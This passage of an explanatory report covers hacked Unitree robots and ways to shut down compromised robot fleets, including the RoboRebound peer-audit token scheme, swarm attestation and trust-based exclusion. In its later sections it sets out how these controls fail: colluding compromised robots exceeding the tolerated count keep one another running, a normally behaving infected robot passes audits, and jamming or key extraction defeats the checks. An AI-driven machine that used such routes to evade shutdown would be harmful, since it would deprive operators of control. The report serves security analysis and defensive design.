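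The researchers argued that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots nearby and infect them without human help. The program they published only reboots a robot. Because a reboot is an unwanted interruption, it is more direct evidence for critics of remote off switches than for people who fear unstoppable machines. In its assessment, attached to the official record, the US cybersecurity agency rates the possible technical impact as total but classes the attack as not automatable, which seems to conflict with the prediction that it would spread by itself.

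Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. After the company stopped replying in July, they made their findings public. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Another weakness, made public in February 2026, would let someone make altered versions of Unitree's software updates that the robots would still trust, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The weakness appeared to affect every model Unitree sold at the time. Signing software is supposed to prevent this, but it fails if outsiders can obtain the secret it depends on. An attacker would still need a way to get the altered update onto other people's robots, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the advisory behind the entry. AHA! did not warn Unitree beforehand, citing the company's past hostility to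 such reports.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over a G1, one of which again started from Bluetooth. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the Bluetooth flaw in G1 software up to version 1.5.2. The 2025 flaw had affected versions up to 1.4.4, so a robot updated past that version could still be attacked through much the same feature.

Unitree handled this report better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company closed a gap in its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. The repair stopped strangers from using the service to get the key to someone else's robot, but owners could still recover the key to their own, according to *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026). When the flaws were disclosed on 27 August, nobody had confirmed a software release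 for the robot itself that fixed either one.

| Claim about Unitree's robots | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One flaw affects several models | Confirmed for four models in 2025; unconfirmed beyond the G1 for the 2026 flaws |
| An attacker nearby can take complete control | Demonstrated on the G1 in 2026 |
| One robot can attack another | Argued in 2025; tested in 2026 with two robots in one room |
| The attack can spread through a warehouse | Argued |
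| An attacker can switch off collision detection | Argued |

Real attacks are also scarce. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) quotes a review that found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids. This is only weak reassurance, because there were few humanoids when the review appeared and there are now many more.

### How fast a stop would have to be

Suppose every infected robot infects one more each hour. The number then doubles hourly, so one infected robot becomes 32 in five hours and 1,024 in ten. If the operator's stop does not work on infected robots, people have to go to each one and take out its battery. Suppose they can reach 50 an hour. The table compares a response that begins after five hours with one that begins after six.

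| Time since the response began | Infected robots, response after 5 hours | Infected robots, response after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 32 | 64 |
| 1 hour | 14 | 78 |
| 2 hours | 0 | 106 |
| 3 hours | 0 | 162 |

With 32 infected robots, the crews finish within two hours, but with 64 they fall further behind every hour, although they work just as fast. At 50, they remove exactly as many as the spread adds. The example also assumes that the crews know which robots to switch off, which would be hard to tell if infected robots behaved normally.

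Actual spread over Bluetooth would probably be patchier. In a laboratory with 20 robots, the infection would run out of new targets within five hours. It could then reach another building only if somebody carried a robot there or the attacker found another route. An attacker who gained control of a manufacturer's update service could alter every connected robot in one night, which is worse than doubling and too fast for any crew to keep up with.

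A remote disable can still help if the operator sends it to the healthy robots. If 32 robots out of 1,000 are infected, shutting down the other 968 stops the infection from spreading while the crews deal with the 32. The order has to switch off each robot's computer and radio as well as its motors, since a stationary robot with its Bluetooth on can still catch the infection. But this halts almost the entire fleet to contain a problem in 3% of it. It also gives an attacker an easy way to cause a mass shutdown, by infecting a few robots and letting the operator stop the rest.

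### Different software on different robots

Operators could slow the spread by mixing robots that run different software. Suppose an infected robot comes within range of six others before somebody switches it off. If all six run the same software, it infects all six. If the site has an even mixture of six unrelated systems, it infects one on average. With eight systems, the average falls to 0.75, so the outbreak dies out. The mixture has to exist within each building. A company that buys one model for every site in the north and another for every site in the south gets much less benefit.

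Triton is the best evidence that differences between systems limit an attack. The FBI notes that its makers built it for a specific controller model and a small range of software versions. In an early analysis, *TRISIS Malware* (2017), the security company Dragos judged that Triton probably posed no immediate threat to Schneider Electric's other customers, let alone to other manufacturers' products. But Triton copied itself between the refinery's controllers, which were alike. Attackers could also reuse its method, even if they needed new code.

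Diversity is expensive because an operator needs separate spare parts, training and updates for each kind of robot. More systems also mean more flaws to find, so small attacks may become more frequent even as large ones become rarer. And different products may be less varied than they look. Unitree's robot dog and humanoid had the same weak point. Quarta and colleagues found that most factory-arm controllers on the market had a similar software architecture, though they caution that similar architecture does not necessarily mean the same flaws.

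Running the stop on a trusted component inside each robot is probably cheaper than making the robots differ from one another. An attacker would then need a second flaw to defeat the stop, even if all 1,000 robots were identical. In a humanoid, however, that component would have to sit the robot down, which takes a much more complicated program than opening a relay.

### Faster updates

Fleet operators prefer to repair the flaw on every machine before anyone exploits it. How quickly they can do this depends largely on where the flaw is. Unitree changed its own cloud service, which protected every G1 at once without the owners having to do anything. A flaw in the robot's software takes longer to repair because the manufacturer has to write and test a new version and every owner has to install it.

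Owners have reasons to delay updates, which can introduce new faults or stop production. A vice-president of the robot maker FANUC, quoted by Quarta and colleagues, put the potential loss from unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 a minute. A planned update during a night shift or a holiday costs much less, but the robots remain vulnerable until then.

Updates are also much better at preventing an outbreak than at ending one. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could hide a program in a robot's start-up routine and block new software without the owner's knowledge. The update would fix uninfected robots but leave the flaw in infected ones. In the hourly example, an update that reached every uninfected robot within a day would come too late, since the infection would have spread to more than 1,000 robots in ten hours.

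Faster updates may also conflict with the delay Ruter introduced to inspect incoming software for its buses. Waiting a week to inspect each update lowers the risk of installing a malicious one, but it also leaves the flaws that genuine updates repair in place for another week. A sensible compromise is to test urgent repairs on a few machines for some hours and hold routine updates for longer.

### Stopping a robot does not stop a program

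When software copies itself from one robot to another, the second robot's hard-wired emergency stop, if it has one, still works, as the engineers argue. But pressing the button on the first robot no longer ends the danger, because the same program is now running on the second. The first robot may even continue to infect others while it stands still, because an emergency stop normally cuts power to the motors and leaves the computer on. Safety engineers designed the stop to protect people from a moving machine, and it does that even if the computer keeps running. To keep the software from spreading, somebody also has to switch off the computer or cut its radio link.

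Robots are easier to contain than software in other respects. A G1 runs for about two hours on a battery, so an operator who locks up the chargers and spare batteries will soon halt a whole fleet. Software written for a G1 might also run on an office computer, but it needs a G1 or a very similar robot to walk around or push anyone over.

Copies of altered software matter most when somebody restarts the machines. Whoever resets an emergency stop normally checks that nobody is in the way and that the obvious fault is gone. Neither check would detect altered software in a robot's permanent memory. Before restarting the fleet, the operator has to reinstall trusted software on every unit, including those in storage or away for repair, because one infected robot that returns later can infect the others again.

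## Whether machines in a group can check and disable one another

Crews who find infected robots and remove their batteries by hand soon fall behind a fast outbreak. Other robots are usually much closer to the infected ones. If each robot could check its neighbours and shut down any that misbehaved, the group would not need a crew or a link to the operator. Distribution would then strengthen this method of shutdown, although it makes most others harder.

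Sceptics can reply that an attacker who can alter one robot can probably alter the robots that check it. Critics of remote off switches can also object that every robot in such a group would hold part of an off switch for the others.

### Swarms with simpler stops

In November 2021, one operator controlled 84 drones and 90 ground vehicles in a field experiment for DARPA, the US military's research agency. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a radio network in which the vehicles relayed messages for one another. The first messaging software used on this network could not handle more than a few tens of vehicles, because so many radios transmitting at once caused heavy data loss. The drones' emergency stop therefore has the advantage of using a separate radio channel, on which the operator can order every drone to land and disarm.

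An overloaded network cannot delay that order, and a compromised drone cannot block it by failing to relay it. But the emergency channel shares the 2.4 GHz range with the ordinary network, so one jammer might block both. The drones also need working flight control to land.

*SwarmNxt* (Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) gives each drone a supervising program instead. This "Safety Node" orders a landing, without waiting for a person to notice a problem, if the drone leaves a set zone or its position estimate becomes too uncertain. Six of these drones flew indoors for about two hours in total without a collision, though nobody was attacking them. The supervisor is still software, and it depends on position data that cameras in the room supply through a central computer, so false data could keep it from acting.

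### How RoboRebound disables a robot

*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which robots check one another. To show what compromised robots can do, the researchers simulated a flock of 125 in which 10 sent out false positions. The other robots steered around machines that were not there, and the flock never reached its destination. The researchers then examined 34 published methods of coordinating robots and found some form of this weakness in every one.

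Data centres often guard against a faulty computer by running several copies of a program and following the majority. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this works poorly for robots, because someone who captures a robot can take over all the copies on board, and copies on other robots are out of reach whenever the radio link drops. They therefore let a compromised robot misbehave, but only for a short, limited time.

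Each robot has a main computer, which an attacker may take over, and two small trusted components. A sensor chip passes readings to the main computer. An actuator chip passes the main computer's commands to the motors and carries all of the computer's radio messages.

1. Both chips keep a running code of everything that passes through them. Each new code is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ), where dᵢ is the new entry, ‖ means "joined to" and H is a hash function, which turns data into a short code that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. If the main computer changes or omits an entry, all the later codes come out differently.
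2. The main computer stores the full record and regularly asks nearby robots to audit it. It sends them the latest stretch of the record, the state of its software at the start of that stretch, and the running codes, which the chips authenticate with a secret key.
3. Each neighbour recalculates the codes to confirm that the record is complete. It then starts a copy of the robot's control software from the same state, feeds in the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded commands and messages.
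4. If everything matches, the neighbour's actuator chip issues an audit token, a short authenticated message that names both robots and carries the time of the request. If anything differs, the neighbour ignores the request.
5. The audited robot's own actuator chip counts its fresh tokens. If it finds fewer than f + 1, where f is the number of compromised robots the design tolerates, it erases its key and puts the robot into a safe mode.

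An actuator chip without a key does not pass on motor commands or radio messages. Blocking the radio messages partly solves a problem with ordinary emergency stops, which keep an infected robot from moving but not from infecting others. The designer chooses the safe mode, which may be a kill switch or a simpler controller. A humanoid or a drone would need the simpler controller so that it could sit down or land.

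### Why four tokens when f is three

Suppose the design tolerates three compromised robots. A robot then needs tokens from four different robots, because three tokens might all come from compromised ones. At least one of the four must come from an honest robot, which has replayed the record and found nothing wrong. The rule leaves a small margin because no robot can issue a token to itself. If only three robots are compromised, each can get at most two tokens without passing an honest audit.

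Suppose tokens last 10 seconds. A robot requests and receives four tokens at second 12, and an attacker takes it over at second 15.

| Second | Event | Fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Four neighbours approve the record | 4 |
| 15 | The robot starts to misbehave | 4 |
| 16 | Honest neighbours reject the new record; two compromised robots approve it | 6 |
| 22 | The four old tokens expire, and the actuator chip disables the robot | 2 |

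The attacker has seven seconds in this case and could never have more than ten. Refusing further audits or driving out of radio range would not help, because the actuator chip counts tokens and the old ones would still expire. The token works like a taxi's expiring permission to drive, except that neighbouring machines renew it instead of the company's server.

Seven seconds can still be too long. Gandhi and colleagues mention warehouse robots that travel at 8 metres per second, which would cover 56 metres in that time. They suggest keeping some distance between robots. People nearby would also need faster protection, such as the laser scanners and speed limits used on factory robots.

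### What ran on a robot and what ran in a simulator

The team built the two chips into a wheeled robot and timed each operation, but ran all the group tests in simulation.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the trusted programs simple? | Working code | 106 lines for the sensor chip, 145 for the actuator chip |
| Can cheap chips run them? | Timings on chips costing about €3 each | Calculated worst-case load of 5.99% for the sensor chip and 17.28% for the actuator chip, with f = 3 and ten neighbours |
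| Does the cost grow with the group? | Simulations of 16 to 324 robots | At constant spacing, each robot's data traffic levels off, because it deals only with neighbours in radio range |
| Does the system stop an attack? | Simulation of 25 robots | The compromised robot is soon disabled |

The most persuasive result is that the programs are so short. An engineer can read 251 lines in an afternoon, and it may be possible to prove mathematically that they work as intended. Nobody could do either for the control software of a modern robot.

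In the 25-robot simulation, an attacker took over one robot at 15 seconds and used it to send false positions in the names of the others. Without RoboRebound, the attack was still keeping the flock from its destination when the run ended at 150 seconds. With RoboRebound, the compromised robot briefly disturbed the formation before its tokens ran out, and the rest finished roughly where they had without an attack. No uncompromised robot went into safe mode in any of the experiments.

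Gandhi and colleagues call this run an illustration and base their security claim on a written argument that nobody without the key can forge a record or a token. The argument looks sound on its assumptions, but the run tested only one compromised robot. It did not test several working together, which is the harder case and the reason the system requires f + 1 tokens.

### What a replay misses

An audit detects misbehaviour, so a compromised robot that behaves normally will pass. Gandhi and colleagues consider this limit unavoidable and point out that such a robot does no harm until it departs from its program, and the time taken to detect it is counted from then. That is a good answer for one robot, but it is less reassuring if an attacker quietly takes over hundreds and has them all misbehave at once.

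These audits also miss faults in the original software. If a taxi's software misreads a closed lane, another taxi running the same software will misread the recorded images in the same way and approve the result. The audits would not have caught the faults behind Waymo's recalls. They would also miss a person spoofing a sensor, because the sensor chip certifies what the sensor reported, whether or not it was true.

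Replay also requires deterministic control software, which always gives the same output from the same state and inputs. Many conventional controllers are deterministic, but learned controllers may not be, because some select actions at random and graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, which changes the last digits of the result. These differences would cause uncompromised robots to fail their audits and shut down. Engineers can often remove the differences by recording the random choices and fixing the order of calculation, though this usually slows the software.

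The computing load is probably a bigger obstacle. Toumieh and colleagues use a small neural network to judge distances, yet their software occupies 95% of the drone's graphics processor when the network is running. With f = 3, every drone must be audited four times per round, so each drone must also carry out four audits on average. Its processor has room for one network, but it would have to run its own and replay four others.

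The records would also be large. Each drone feeds eight images of 256 by 160 points into the network about seven times a second. At one byte per point, that is about 2.3 megabytes a second, nearly 3,000 times as much as the robots in the RoboRebound simulation recorded. Sending it to four neighbours would take more than 70 megabits a second per drone, while Gandhi and colleagues say robot radios usually carry between a few kilobits and tens of megabits a second. They also note that tiny chips would have trouble handling the data from a laser scanner. A designer could compress the images. Another option is to treat the network's output as an input and replay only the steps that follow, but the replay would then not check the network itself.

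A check that needs less computation would compare a robot's actions with fixed limits. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots that run large AI models, recommends fast geometric checks on every movement and slower reviews by a large model when something looks unusual. It notes that large models are too slow to judge every action. Neighbouring robots could apply such limits to robots whose software they cannot replay, but a robot can still do a lot of damage while obeying limits such as a maximum speed.

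### Honest robots without enough neighbours

A robot that loses contact with its group shuts down even if nothing is wrong with it, so the scheme suits a crowded warehouse better than a forest search in which robots spread out. Robots also need more neighbours as more of the group is compromised. If f compromised robots refuse to issue tokens, an honest robot needs f + 1 honest neighbours, so the group needs at least 2f + 2 members in radio range of one another, which is eight for f = 3 and 22 for f = 10.

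A group of the minimum size can also fail all at once. Suppose the system disables three of eight robots for misbehaving. The remaining five can each collect exactly the four tokens they need to keep running. If one then runs out of battery, the other four can collect only three each, and they all shut down. Spare members would prevent this, and operators would need them most in drone swarms, where every shutdown means a landing.

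Attackers could deliberately use the same rule by surrounding an uncompromised robot with compromised ones to cut it off from the others. Gandhi and colleagues reply that radio normally reaches past the nearest machines, and cite outdoor tests with near-perfect reception within 20 metres. As with other expiring permissions, a jammer could also disable the whole group without compromising any robot, although the attacker would have to be nearby.

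### When one flaw reaches more than f robots

The limit f is based on the assumption that an attacker can take over only a few robots. A flaw shared by every robot could let an attacker take over many, and those robots could then issue tokens to one another whatever their records contain. The table applies RoboRebound's rules to 20 robots, all in range of one another, with f = 3.

| Compromised robots | What happens to them | What happens to the honest robots |
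|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Disabled soon after they misbehave | Keep running |
| 5 to 15 | Can keep one another running indefinitely | Keep running |
| 16 or more | Can keep one another running indefinitely | Shut down if the compromised robots withhold tokens |

The published guarantee covers up to three compromised robots. With four, no margin is left, because each can get three tokens from the others and is one short of the four it needs. Five compromised robots can supply one another with all four. Once 16 are compromised, the four honest robots can get only three honest tokens each, and the safeguard can disable them while the compromised robots continue.

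RoboRebound works against infections that spread slowly. An infected robot fails its next audit if it sends messages that its proper software would not have sent. If tokens last 10 seconds and each infection takes an hour, the first robot shuts down long before it can infect a second. This holds only if the infection travels over the radio that the actuator chip controls. Researchers found flaws in a Bluetooth feature of Unitree robots, and protecting against infections that use those flaws would require a chip on the Bluetooth link as well. Audits also would not stop a malicious update that reached every robot at once.

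Raising f makes the group harder to take over, but every robot then needs more audits and more neighbours. Another option is to run different operating systems on different robots. If 24 robots are split evenly among six unrelated operating systems, a flaw in one system compromises four robots, so f = 4 is enough. However, the robots still have to replay one another's control software and get identical results, so that software must be the same on all of them or available to all of them. A flaw in it would still affect all 24. The operator could also require one token from a well-guarded fixed station, which would make the group less independent.

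### Ignoring a robot without stopping it

Much other research on compromised robots aims to keep them from misleading the group. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) describes a hardware experiment in which five honest robots had to agree on a heading while three malicious ones posed as nine. The honest robots adopted the malicious heading and crashed when they had no protection, but with protection they excluded all the malicious messages and settled on a heading within the range of their starting headings.

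Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* that, under mild assumptions, honest robots can coordinate despite any number of malicious ones. The robots use properties of the radio signal to judge which others to trust. The proof removes the limit f for coordination among honest robots, but it doesn't show that they can stop a malicious one. A malicious robot that the others ignore still controls its own motors and can drive into a shelf or a person.

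Groups can also expel the wrong members. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) tested swarms that vote robots out, including one in which each newcomer had a 50% chance of being malicious. That swarm eventually removed the malicious robots, but also many honest ones. This happened partly because a rule against collusion treated reports close to the group's average as suspicious, and honest reports move towards the average as the robots reach agreement. The swarm did worse when newcomers gained voting power too early, because malicious robots could then vote together to remove honest ones.

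Wrongly expelling a robot does less harm if it can return. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) gives less weight to robots that perform badly and lets them regain their reputation if they recover. This suits a robot with a dirty sensor but is far too lenient for one that is about to hit somebody. RoboRebound comes closer to actually stopping a robot because it acts on the motors, which it can do only because of the chip inside the misbehaving robot.

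### Proving which software a robot runs

Remote attestation lets a verifier check whether a device's software has been altered. The verifier sends the device a random number. A protected part of the device calculates a code from that number and the installed software, authenticates the code with a secret key and sends it back. Altered software produces a different code, and the random number prevents the device from reusing an old answer.

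Checking thousands of devices one by one is slow. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) presented the first attestation scheme for whole swarms. The verifier sends a request to one device, which passes it to its neighbours, and they pass it on in turn, forming a tree that spans the swarm. Each device checks the ones below it, adds up how many passed and sends the totals back. The swarm passes only if every deployed device passes, and a device that does not answer counts as compromised. In simulations of up to 1,000,000 devices in a tree, the time needed grew only logarithmically with the number of devices.

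For very large swarms, Asokan and colleagues suggest checking a random sample. With more than 100,000 devices, a sample of about 9% gives 95% confidence with a margin of error of one percentage point. This is useful for maintenance, but it would miss a single compromised device about 91% of the time, so it cannot show that every device will stop.

Movement and timing also cause problems. *PADS* (2018) points out that SEDA needs all the devices to stay connected throughout the check, which moving robots may not manage. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) addresses the gap between different devices' checks. An attacker may take over device A just after it passes, while the verifier is still waiting for device B, and the verifier then wrongly concludes that both are sound. The paper's scheme makes all the devices start their checks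 at nearly the same time. In its example of a network 10,000 devices deep, with a delay of one millisecond per step, this shrinks the gap from 10 seconds to about one millisecond. The prototype had three devices.

The same design gives a trusted component control of each device's main network connection and a timer, so malicious software cannot discard or delay the verifier's request. A designer could probably send a stop order through such a component too. This might be more useful for remote shutdown than attestation, because an intruder who controlled the rest of the robot could not block the order. The component would not protect against jamming or physical tampering, which the design does not address.

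Some schemes try to detect physical tampering by assuming that it takes a device offline for a while. In *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), neighbours exchange heartbeats and report any device that stops sending them. In *slimIoT* (2018), the group regularly changes a shared key, so a device that was offline during a change cannot rejoin. Neither scheme can easily distinguish tampering from a flat battery.

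In Hsu and colleagues' system, a cloud service attests the devices, but its staff cannot access them without the owner's authorisation. Fleet-wide checks therefore do not require giving a cloud company the power to shut down the whole fleet. When drones check one another directly, attackers can target the checks. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists replayed proofs and compromised attestation servers among the attacks these checks must withstand.

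Attestation and replay have largely different weaknesses.

| Situation | Replay with tokens | Attestation of installed software |
|---|---|---|
| Altered software that still behaves normally | Passes | Fails the check |
| Attack on a running program that leaves the installed software unchanged | Fails once behaviour changes | Usually passes |
| Fault in the original software | Passes | Passes |
| Controller that gives varying results | Honest robots may fail | Works normally |
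| Consequence of failing | The robot's own chip disables it | The verifier receives a report |

An actuator chip could require both kinds of proof before it lets the motors run. Learned controllers that take too much computation to replay would then at least have to be the approved version. If an attacker had altered robots and left them waiting to act all at once, attestation would also catch many of them before they acted.

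### Who holds the keys

Both methods work only if attackers cannot extract the secrets stored in the hardware. In RoboRebound, every robot in a group holds the same key, so anyone who extracted it from one chip could forge tokens for all of them. Gandhi and colleagues assume that an attacker captures robots only briefly and lacks the equipment to open a chip or rewire a circuit board. That assumption is reasonable for a warehouse thief but not for an army that can send a captured drone to a laboratory.

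The owner of a RoboRebound group can defeat its checks without altering the hardware, because the owner keeps the master key and decides which control software counts as correct. If an army installs software that ignores orders to turn back, every drone in the swarm will replay its neighbours' records, find that they ignored the order as the software requires, and issue the tokens that keep them flying.
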